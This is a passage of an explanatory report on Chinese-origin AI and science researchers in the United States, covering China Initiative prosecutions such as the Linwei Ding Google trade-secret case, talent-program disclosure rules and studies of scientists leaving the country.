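Google led the ranking in 2022, and Peking University led it in 2025. Google may have lost some good researchers, but it may also have allowed its researchers to publish less. The Economist notes that America's leading AI talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive laboratories, while Chinese developers' habit of releasing their models openly may encourage them to publish at conferences. Both tendencies would lower the American share of NeurIPS authors even if nobody moved.

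The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is well below the 35 per cent of US-based NeurIPS authors with a Chinese undergraduate degree, but the list included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China. These lists cover only two companies and neither is a representative sample, but they suggest that Chinese-origin researchers are as important inside the secretive laboratories as in the published record.

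According to AI World, which analysed NeurIPS 2025 by affiliation, many of the leading authors combine a university post with a research position at a major AI company. If the two jobs are in different countries, a count that gives each person one workplace depends on which job is used.

Counting researchers by their current workplace can leave out much of their careers, as Kaiming He's shows. He graduated from Tsinghua, earned his doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues wrote the 2015 paper on deep residual learning, a method for training much deeper neural networks that most generative AI models now use. He now has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a part-time post at Google DeepMind. A 2025 count would include him as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States, although he did his most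 influential work at an American company's laboratory in China and anyone could read it.

Counts of people also leave out the computing power available to them. Sheehan and Zhuang consider access to the most advanced chips a major American advantage over China. A researcher who moves from a leading Californian laboratory to Beijing brings their knowledge but may have fewer or older chips, and so run fewer large experiments. Chinese companies have built strong models under these limits, and some of DeepSeek's best-known work is on reducing the computing needed. Even so, a 41 per cent share of NeurIPS authors doesn't amount to 41 per cent of the world's ability to build frontier AI, and each returnee adds more to a country that can supply the chips they need.

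## What did the United States prosecute, and what was proved?

The US government worried more about hidden part-time ties to China than about permanent returns. Under the China Initiative, the Justice Department brought criminal charges for conduct ranging from stealing trade secrets to leaving a Chinese job off a grant application.

### The Senate report on talent plans

In November 2019, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations set out the government's concerns in a bipartisan report, *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*. Its staff had reviewed Thousand Talents contracts, some of which forbade the scientist to disclose the agreement, gave the Chinese institution rights over the resulting intellectual property, or let the scientist leave only with the institution's permission. The staff concluded that such terms encouraged people to lie to American funding agencies and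 to set up "shadow labs" in China that repeated work the agencies were already paying for.

If a Chinese contract has a secrecy clause, a professor with a federal grant must either break the contract by telling the funding agency about the post or risk breaking American law by keeping quiet.

The staff also described a talent plan member who took more than 30,000 electronic files from an Energy Department laboratory before leaving for China. They blamed American agencies too, because China had recruited openly for years and the FBI had taken nearly two years to pass information about likely participants to the agencies that fund research. The staff gave examples but did not estimate how many of the thousands of participants had signed such clauses or handed anything over.

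### Stealing secrets and hiding ties

Prosecutors used two groups of laws that require very different evidence. The first covers theft of trade secrets, including economic espionage. The second covers false statements and grant fraud, which involve deceiving the government and can be committed without sending anything to China.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
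|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | The defendant stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to it | 15 years |
| Trade secret theft | The defendant stole a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this would harm its owner | 10 years |
| False statement | The defendant knowingly and wilfully misled the government about something material | 5 years |
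| Wire fraud | The defendant used electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception | 20 years, in most cases |

Suppose a professor of materials science has a paid summer post in Wuhan and leaves it off her application for a federal grant. To convict her of making a false statement, prosecutors must show that she meant to mislead the agency and that the omission was material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision. She could be convicted even if all her research was publishable. If she instead worked for a chemical company and copied its formulas for a business partner in China, prosecutors would have to show that the formulas were secret and that she knew the theft would hurt the company to convict her of stealing trade secrets. To convict her of economic espionage, they would also need to connect the theft to a foreign state.

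That connection can be loose. According to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*, the court held on appeal that an intent to benefit a foreign government was enough for the crime. It rejected the argument of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, that the government must have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Zheng had sought funding and partnerships from Chinese government bodies and universities, and received 24 months in prison.

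The Justice Department pursued hidden ties even where nobody had stolen anything. It argued that concealment reflected a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). If so, each undisclosed contract matters as part of a pattern. But a jury has to decide whether a particular defendant deceived a particular agency, and evidence about China's general strategy does little to show that.

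### The record of the China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. According to *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022), an alert from the American law firm Skadden, the Initiative aimed to counter threats to national security from China. Its goals included prosecuting trade secret theft and finding a way to deal with "non-traditional collectors", officials' term for researchers and others whom China might recruit to pass on technology.

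The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so the best early record is MIT Technology Review's database of 77 cases and about 150 defendants. It showed that about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by December 2021. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both economic espionage and trade secret theft. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly undisclosed ties to China. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

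The conviction rate is lower than is typical for federal defendants, partly because several of the accused were hackers and others living in China, beyond the reach of American courts, and many cases were still open. These reasons explain little about the academic cases, whose defendants were nearly all in the United States. Using the same database, The Wire China reported that prosecutors had indicted about 20 academics, one of them for stealing secrets, and that four had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Later counts found that about 150 academics had been investigated and about two dozen charged, so about five in six of those investigated never faced a criminal charge.

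Prosecutors did best in cases where someone had taken a company's secrets. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, stole formulas for coatings used inside drink cans and planned to make the coatings in China with help from a Thousand Talents award. A jury convicted her of economic espionage and trade secret theft in 2021, and a judge sentenced her to 14 years in prison, although an appeals court later ordered a new sentencing. Her case is about the clearest example of the danger the Senate staff had described.

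Disclosure cases also succeeded when the deception was plain. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, asked for leave to care for a new baby when he was actually planning to work in China under a Thousand Talents contract. He pleaded guilty to fraud and served three months. An immunologist at Ohio State University was sentenced to 37 months for hiding his Chinese ties while using federal grants. Neither man was convicted of stealing secrets, but their conduct seems more serious than a paperwork error.

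### Lieber, Chen and Hu

The three best-known academic cases all concerned disclosure. Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, had joined Thousand Talents and had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology that offered up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. He told Defense Department investigators in 2018 that nobody had asked him to take part in the program, and he did not report some of his Chinese income to the tax authorities. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts, two of making false statements and four of tax and bank-reporting offences.

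The government had strong evidence that Lieber lied, including a recorded interview in which he described carrying cash home from China. It did not accuse him of passing on secrets. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine. Prosecutors had charged him over a part-time tie to China, and he now works there full-time, leading a brain research institute in Shenzhen.

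The case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, never reached trial. Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 with failing to tell the Energy Department about Chinese affiliations in a grant application. They also pointed to millions of dollars from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT said the money was for the institute, not for Chen personally. Energy Department officials then told prosecutors that the missing information would not have stopped the grant. If so, the omission was probably not material. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year after the arrest, admitting that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to Dechert's law firm alert *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*.

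Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, went to trial. Congress bars NASA from using its money to collaborate with China, and Hu had a post at Beijing University of Technology. The Justice Department argued that Hu defrauded NASA by hiding the post to stay eligible for its funding. An FBI agent admitted in court to falsely suggesting to the University of Tennessee that Hu was linked to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count because he found no adequate evidence that Hu intended to defraud NASA.

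Feng Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was the first academic charged under the Initiative, over an undisclosed post at Fuzhou University. A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three of them, and in 2024 an appeals court overturned the last because the government had not shown that the omission could have affected any funding decision. The ruling makes it harder to attribute the Initiative's other failed prosecutions to bad luck, because prosecutors had brought several of them without establishing that the missing information mattered to the agencies.

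### Why the Justice Department closed it

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in a speech on 23 February 2022, after a months-long review. One of the two main reasons Olsen (2022) gave in *Countering Nation-State Threats* was that Russia, Iran and North Korea were also becoming more aggressive, so a program devoted to one country did not match the threat. An official described the old focus as "myopic", according to KSL's *Justice Department to end Trump-era program targeting threats posed by China*.

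The other reason was trust. Grouping cases under one country's name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied lower standards to people with ties to China, The Washington Times (2022) reported. Olsen argued that this also damaged national security by alienating the communities that Beijing targets, according to NextShark's *Justice Department ends Trump administration’s ‘China Initiative’ amid anti-Asian claims*.

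He did not concede that prosecutors had been biased. Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022) quotes him as calling the department's actions "driven by genuine national security concerns". His reasons were about appearances and priorities, but the courtroom record must also have mattered. Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022) noted that the decision followed the loss of high-profile cases against scientists of Chinese origin. Andrew Lelling, who had charged both Lieber and Chen as US attorney in Boston, had already written that the Initiative had "lost its focus".

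Olsen said his division would supervise future cases about academic disclosure and assess the evidence of intent, materiality and a link to national security. If that evidence was weak, the government could use civil or administrative penalties instead of prosecuting. Investigations of theft continued much as before, which is why Dechert called the Initiative dead in name only.

### Linwei Ding and the Google files

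The main AI case began after the Initiative closed. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding, in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centers. From May 2022 to April 2023, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government classed 105 of them as trade secrets.

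The files were valuable because they covered most of what it takes to build a computer for training frontier AI. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they described Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Few scientific papers contain such information, so this case is a better test than the academic cases of what one person could take from a leading AI company to China.

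In mid-2022 Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By 2023 he was running his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and telling investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while Ding was in China. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023 after learning that he had presented the start-up to investors.

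Late that year Ding also applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, promising to help China reach "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". The talent plan became central to the prosecution. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft, a charge that does not require a link to the Chinese state. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* describes talent programs as schemes that pay people working abroad to send their knowledge to China.

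Ding's lawyers said the documents were personal notes he kept to remember his own work, according to The Wire China. They also argued that Google had not protected the files as secrets, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell any. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

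Judge Vince Chhabria expressed unease about the espionage charges in April 2025, saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial, ruling, as the court in Zheng's appeal had, that the law did not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft.

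The uploads ended in April 2023, but the evidence that Ding hoped to work with the Chinese state began in September 2023, when he applied to the talent plan. After the verdict, Chhabria told prosecutors that it was a "real stretch" to infer that Ding already had that intention in the spring. They replied that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese government, and that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had not told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

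On 20 August 2026 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasoning that even the late-2023 evidence showed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to work for the state, and Chhabria saw no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to an official.

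This is a narrow reading of what it means to benefit a government. The Justice Department said that Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips. A state that obtains a working supercomputer surely benefits, even if the seller only wanted money. The timing is a harder problem for prosecutors. Their best answer to it was the December download, which they had not properly put to the jury.

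Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The prison term is light next to the three years that John Harold Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser, received in July 2026 for lying to investigators about China (Bloomberg, *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case*, 2026).

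ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions. Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If the appeals court disagrees with Chhabria, it could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. In October the State Department, which did not need a jury verdict to act, imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up program that had invested in it and three related Chinese entities.

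For now, the government has proved that a Google engineer stole AI secrets to build a company in China. It has not proved that he did it for the Chinese state. Nor has it proved that a talent program prompted him, since he began copying files more than a year before he applied to one.

### Do few convictions mean little risk?

Defenders of the prosecutions reply that a low conviction rate is a poor guide to how much China gains through hidden contracts. Espionage is hard to prove because much of the evidence is in China, intent has to be inferred, and the government may drop a case to avoid revealing classified sources in court. Ding's acquittal fits this argument, because there was a real theft of valuable technology and the charge still failed on one element. Prosecutors also cannot charge a scientist for carrying home skills and unpublished ideas, which may be more valuable than stolen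 files.

They can also point to cases that did involve both a talent program and a theft. The You case is one. Another is that of Chenguang Gong, a Californian engineer who stole sensor technology from a defence contractor and was sentenced to nearly four years in prison. He had applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programs while working for American companies, and the Justice Department's sentencing memorandum referred to his efforts to benefit the Chinese military.

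The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. After an acquittal, we know roughly as little as we did before the charge. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in early 2022 that the bureau was opening about two new China-related counterintelligence cases a day, but that rate measures suspicion. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied foreign influence on research for the National Science Foundation (NSF) and concluded that the scale of the problem was poorly defined. Nobody has since published a reliable estimate of how many talent program members passed on anything they shouldn't have.

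Agents investigated about 150 academics and formally accused almost none of theft, so either theft was rare among them or criminal investigation was a bad way to find it. Both possibilities are reasons to prefer clear disclosure rules, which let an agency refuse funding to someone with a conflicting contract without having to prove intent.

### The rules on talent programs now

Congress had begun writing such rules before the Initiative closed. The defence authorization act for 2021 required people applying for federal research money to disclose all their current and pending support, including foreign sources, and to certify that the list was complete. A presidential memorandum issued the month the act became law directed agencies to make their requirements consistent. This dealt with a problem in the earlier cases, where defendants could argue that the forms were unclear.

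The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 went further and barred federal research awards to anyone taking part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". A program has to meet two conditions to count as malign:

- Its sponsor must be in, or tied to, China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be an institution that the Defense Department has listed.
- It must offer pay, titles, research money or some other benefit in return for at least one of several improper things, such as transferring intellectual property without permission, recruiting other people to the program, hiding the contract from the American employer, or accepting a contract that is nearly impossible to leave.

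Publishing with Chinese colleagues, speaking at a conference in Beijing and ordinary student exchanges do not count.

The NSF has applied the ban since May 2024. Senior researchers named on a proposal must certify that they are not in such a program, and must do so again every year they hold the award. Failing to disclose a contract with such a program is now much easier to prosecute than it was in the Chen and Tao cases, because the omission is plainly material when the agency must refuse the money if it knows about the contract.

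As of December 2026, joining a Chinese talent program is still not a crime in itself. A professor with an NSF grant and a secret two-month contract in Wuhan would lose the grant and could face charges for a false certification. A postdoc who wins a Chinese award for young scientists, resigns and moves to Hefei would normally break no American rule, provided she took no secrets or controlled technology with her. Since 2019, Energy Department employees and laboratory contractors have been barred from joining the talent programs of certain countries at all. Many AI researchers at private companies work without federal grants, so the research funding rules do not apply to them, but trade secret law, export controls and their employment contracts do.

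The government also uses civil penalties against employers, which gives universities good reason to check their professors' contracts themselves. In 2023 Stanford University, without admitting liability, paid $1.9 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign support for 12 faculty members.

Some members of Congress want the Justice Department to run a single program for these prosecutions again. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" in the department, named for the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not take it up. House appropriators then called for the China Initiative's return in their report on the department's 2026 budget, but the final agreement in January 2026 left that out.

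A broader proposal, the SAFE Research Act, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated with institutions tied to China and other adversaries. The House added it to its defence bill in September 2025, but negotiators removed it before the bill became law that December. Because it covered joint papers and shared students as well as paid contracts, it would have penalized many scientists who had never been offered a place in a talent program.

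## Did the investigations drive scientists out?

Prosecutors charged only about two dozen academics under the China Initiative, so if it drove thousands of scientists out of the United States, it must have done so mostly by frightening people who had not been accused. Even a failed case can do lasting damage. In 2015, before the Initiative began, the US government charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with spying, then dropped the case. Before his arrest, Xi had 15 people working on nine federal projects. By 2023 he had one project and one person working on it, according to Chemistry World. Xi stayed at Temple, so he would not appear in any count of departures.

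### Counting the departures

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, counted departures by searching a database of more than 200 million papers for authors with common Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later switched to a foreign one. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

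The researchers also described the departure rate as 75 per cent higher in the last three years, which coincided with the China Initiative. This figure probably compares the average year in 2019–21 with the average year in 2010–18, since that reading fits the reported total of 19,955 departures. Steady growth could produce a similar gap. If departures had grown by a steady 10 per cent a year from 900 to 2,621, the average for the last three years would have been about 74 per cent above the earlier average, with no change of pace in 2018.

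An earlier preprint of the study (Xie et al., 2022) counts 715 moves to China in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. That is a rise of 49 per cent in the three years before the Initiative and 40 per cent in the three years after. If moves had kept rising by the same number each year as in 2015–18, about 3,880 scientists would have gone to China between 2019 and 2021. The actual number was 3,878. This is about 170 more than a projection from the slower average increase since 2010, and about 290 fewer than a projection from the average percentage growth.

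So these figures don't clearly show that the Initiative led more scientists to move to China. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that returns were rising steadily before 2018, though they think the rise then accelerated. Returns might have risen faster if the pandemic had not closed borders in 2020 and 2021. One scientist who answered the team's survey, and who had quit an academic job over what he saw as an anti-Chinese atmosphere, wrote that his family would have left for good if they could have travelled.

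However, the count may include people who barely moved. A scientist with posts in both countries counted as leaving when the American address disappeared from their papers. Holding two posts became risky after 2018, and dual affiliations had fallen sharply by 2021. Some of the scientists counted as leaving may therefore have already done most of their work in China and dropped the American title.

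The investigations don't explain the differences between fields very well either. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal biomedical research, investigated undisclosed foreign ties first and most often, so life scientists had the most to fear. Yet between 2018 and 2021 moves to China rose by only 22 per cent in the life sciences, compared with more than 50 per cent both in engineering and computer science and in mathematics and the physical sciences. Some life scientists may have gone to other countries out of fear, since their field lost more people to all countries combined than any other, over 1,000 in 2021.

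### What scientists said about leaving

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at US universities. Of these, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country and 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them.

The answers about grants are better evidence of the investigations' effects than the answers about leaving. Of the 445 people who wished to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, which is what most of the academic prosecutions were about. Respondents had more varied reasons for feeling unsafe. Two thirds named government investigations, but almost as many named anti-Asian hate and violence. In the past year, 83 per cent of respondents had experienced insults outside work.

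Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the Initiative's effect. They questioned the people they could reach instead of drawing names at random. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, sent the questionnaire through its members and 11 professional associations. People who felt harmed were more likely to reply, and respondents knew the purpose of the survey. Two similar surveys gave similar results, but they may have had the same bias.

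Academics can also think about leaving without doing so. In the same survey, 89 per cent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, and Xie and colleagues write that very few Chinese-American scientists have returned to China, relative to the size of the group. Nobody asked these academics the same questions before 2018, so we can't tell how many would have considered leaving anyway.

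### Scientists with Chinese collaborators

Economists and political scientists have worked around the lack of a baseline by using difference-in-differences, a simpler form of the method that Bassetto and Ippedico applied to Italy's tax break. They take the change in a group exposed to an event and subtract the change in a similar group that was not exposed. This works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the event, so researchers check whether they did so in the years before it.

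*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the NIH investigations. In August 2018 the agency's director wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the investigations had reached at least 214 scientists, 90 per cent of them over resources or activities in China. The exposed group was 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had worked with people in other foreign countries but not with anyone in China.

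Citations fell steeply in both groups after 2018 because newer papers had had less time to collect them, which is why the subtraction matters. They fell about 9 per cent further among scientists with Chinese collaborators. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Jia and colleagues put the extra fall at 10 per cent for papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The number of papers fell by only about 2 per cent.

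The two groups moved in parallel until 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. The fall was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on Chinese coauthors. Both findings are good reasons to blame American pressure on ties with China. But two of the three years after 2018 were pandemic years, when China closed its borders, and in 2020 Beijing stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals. Both changes would have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more than those with German ones, so subtracting the comparison group doesn't remove their effects.

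This design also cannot separate the effect of the NIH letters from that of the China Initiative, which began about two months later. Universities with publicly known cases showed no larger fall than the rest. Fear may have spread across universities, or something broader than the investigations may have caused the fall.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with China. Several had relied on Chinese partners for equipment, laboratories or graduate students. NIH had suspended funding for two of them for several years, and one had nearly closed their laboratory.

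The evidence on departures is much thinner. Judging by the addresses on their papers, scientists with Chinese collaborators became somewhat more likely than the others to leave the United States after 2018. Jia and colleagues call this only suggestive, and the share who left was small. China does not seem to have benefited much from the disruption. In the fields where the investigations did the most damage, both countries' output grew more slowly relative to the rest of the world.

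### Students who went elsewhere

The investigations could also have deterred people who had not yet arrived. The working paper *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) used online CVs to follow 129,223 people who began science and engineering doctorates around the world between 2008 and 2019. It compared students whose names suggested Chinese ethnicity with all the others.

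From 2016, the chance that an ethnically Chinese student would choose an American doctoral program fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students, or 15 per cent of the average rate. The chance fell by 5.7 points among graduates of the most highly ranked universities. Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students who would otherwise have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not.

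The United States lost students, but they mostly didn't stay in China, at least at that stage of their careers. Their chance of enrolling at a Chinese university did not rise, while enrolment in other English-speaking countries rose by 2.2 points.

Graduates who had already trained in the United States also became less likely to take their first job there, by 3.6 percentage points, or 4 per cent. Moves to other English-speaking countries account for less than a quarter of this drop. The rest of these graduates must have gone elsewhere, most likely to China.

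Flynn and colleagues also matched about 45,000 ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States with similar colleagues. After 2016, the Chinese researchers' output fell by 8 to 11 per cent relative to the others, and they stopped publishing at a 10 per cent higher rate. An earlier draft had put the loss at 2 to 6 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. Researchers who stopped publishing had not necessarily left the country, since people who join American companies often stop publishing too.

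These changes began in 2016, more than two years before the China Initiative, so it is hard to blame the Initiative for them. Flynn and colleagues attribute them to a wider hostility that scientists perceived, starting with Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. They found similar falls in output among researchers with no professional ties to China, and a smaller fall among people with Chinese surnames and Western first names, many of whom were probably born in America. The drop in enrolment was concentrated in Republican-leaning states.

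Refusals of student visas for Chinese applicants did not jump in 2016, and new limits on visas for some fields came only in 2018. The data end in 2019, so the pandemic cannot be the cause either. But comparing ethnically Chinese people with others cannot separate the effect of prosecutions from that of speeches, tariffs or insults in the street, because all of them mainly affected the same group. Cases like Xi's predate 2016, so some fear of prosecution may have been part of the hostility's effect from the start.

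In 2021 a survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li found that 50.7 per cent of Chinese scientists in the United States reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 11.7 per cent of non-Chinese scientists.

### Most Chinese graduates still stay

If fear had caused an exodus, fewer Chinese graduates would still live in the United States. The American government tracks where foreign students live about five years after earning a science or engineering (S&E) doctorate. The figures below come from the National Science Board's *Five-year stay rates of foreign students on temporary visas receiving S&E doctorates* (2019) and, for 2023, from *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), a table by the government's science statistics office, NCSES.

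| Year measured | China | India | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 93% | 90% | 64% |
| 2007 | 94% | 83% | 63% |
| 2009 | 89% | 79% | 62% |
| 2011 | 85% | 82% | 66% |
| 2015 | 85% | 83% | 70% |
| 2017 | 83% | 83% | 71% |
| 2023 | 83% | 86% | 73% |

Nearly all of the fall in the Chinese stay rate came before 2012. Part of that fall may not be real, because the figures from before 2011 come from a different source and may not be comparable, according to NCSES's *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* (2026). People who graduated between 2017 and 2019, and spent their early careers under the China Initiative and the pandemic, had the same stay rate in 2023 as the graduates measured in 2017.

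Earlier graduates did not leave in large numbers either. Of the Chinese students who earned doctorates between 2012 and 2014, 85 per cent were still in the United States in 2023. That figure would be surprising if the Initiative had driven out many people who had already settled.

The investigations could still have driven out a modest number of Chinese graduates, even though the Chinese stay rate was stable. Between 2017 and 2023 the Indian rate rose by three points and the overall rate by two. If the Chinese rate would otherwise have followed the same trend, it would have been two or three points higher. That gap is close to the 3.6 points that Flynn and colleagues found using a different method. The share of Chinese doctoral graduates who planned to stay also fell, from 82.7 per cent in 2012–15 to 78.7 per cent in 2020–23, while the share for all countries rose from 73.4 to 76.3 per cent,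 according to NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026).

Immigration rules were pushing Chinese scientists out well before the prosecutions. US law limits how many green cards go to people from any one country, so Chinese applicants wait for years. According to a Cato Institute brief, Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie found that among students who earned doctorates between 2001 and 2013, each additional year of delay lowered the share of Chinese graduates who stayed by 2.4 percentage points. On that estimate, a four-year wait would lower the share by almost ten points, more than the drop between 2007 and 2011. Kahn and MacGarvie also found that graduates were more likely to go home if their country had a strong scientific base, a pull that US policy cannot remove.

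### Departures in 2025 and 2026

The China Initiative ended in 2022, so the latest departures have mostly had other causes. Zhang (2026) reports in *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* that 29 per cent of foreign physicists who earned American doctorates in 2025 had left the country within about six months, nearly double the share a year earlier. The second Trump administration has disrupted research funding, moved to limit foreign students to four years of study, and put a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. It was also reportedly considering the same fee for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work in the United States after their degrees. Some 82 per cent of the foreign physics and astronomy graduates of 2023 and 2024 who stayed had used it.

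American citizens also left at a higher rate, with about 12 per cent going abroad, up from 9 per cent a year earlier and 5 per cent the year before. Citizens don't need visas, so their departures probably reflect shrinking research budgets and job prospects. Subtracting the citizens' rise of 3 points from the foreigners' rise of about 14 leaves about 11 points for causes specific to foreigners, such as the visa changes. This rough comparison assumes that a bad job market affects both groups equally, but it may push out more foreigners, since a foreign graduate without a job offer often has to leave.

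The physicists came from many countries, and the figures do not show where they went or why. Dan Gross, an economist at Duke University, noted that the rate had come close to this level before and that it would take another year or two of data to be sure. Even so, the share of early-career biomedical academics who expected to leave the United States rose from 7 per cent in October 2024 to 28 per cent in March 2025, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research study that Zhang cites.

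The longer-term effect may come from fewer foreign students starting doctorates in the United States. First-year enrolment in American physics and astronomy doctorates has had its largest decline in two decades, excluding 2020, and over 40 per cent of programs received fewer applications from abroad and made fewer offers to foreign students. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that the problem a shrinking supply of Chinese doctoral students poses for American science "may ultimately be larger than the departures".

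### Did the backlash do more than the programs?

Some people in China have said, at least half in jest, that Washington is Beijing's best recruiter. When the Los Angeles computer scientist Zhu Songchun decided to return to China, a widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending such people back. Yisu Zhou, a professor at Duke Kunshan University, recently called American science policy "a gift to the Chinese ambition" to lead the world in science and technology.

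We can roughly compare the two effects. YTT offered about 500 awards a year between 2011 and 2017. If the award caused between a quarter and two thirds of the winners' moves, the range that the Italian tax break and the Chinese mathematics departments suggest, it brought home about 125 to 330 additional people a year. This estimate excludes China's other recruitment programs.

On the most generous reading of Xie and colleagues' yearly figures, the backlash amounted to about 60 moves to China a year above the earlier trend. Data on graduates give a higher estimate. About 5,300 Chinese students a year earn American science and engineering doctorates, so a fall of 3.6 percentage points in the share who stay would mean about 190 fewer staying each year. Subtracting those who went to other English-speaking countries leaves at most about 145 a year who went to China.

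The backlash therefore seems to have brought home no more people than one of China's programs did, and possibly fewer. The comparison is crude, because the YTT figure includes scientists returning from Europe, and the graduate figure reflects all the hostility since 2016, including any effect of the investigations. It also leaves out 2025 and 2026, when the pressure to leave was probably stronger.

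The claim that the investigations drove scientists out is more convincing for established scientists, whom the programs mostly failed to attract. A tenured professor in the United States had little reason to accept a Chinese award for young researchers, but might leave if a colleague were arrested over a grant form. The number of experienced scientists moving to China each year was three to four times its 2005–10 level by 2018 and, outside the life sciences, five to six times that level by 2021. Chinese universities were also offering better senior posts, so part of this rise would have happened without the investigations.

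The investigations also made it harder to work in both countries. Scientists with part-time posts in China had to give up one position, and some gave up the American one. Xi told Chemistry World that on a visit to China he had met researchers whom the US government had prosecuted and who were now doing productive work there. If Hannas and colleagues are right that China gained more from scientists with a base in each country, these moves had drawbacks as well as benefits for Beijing.

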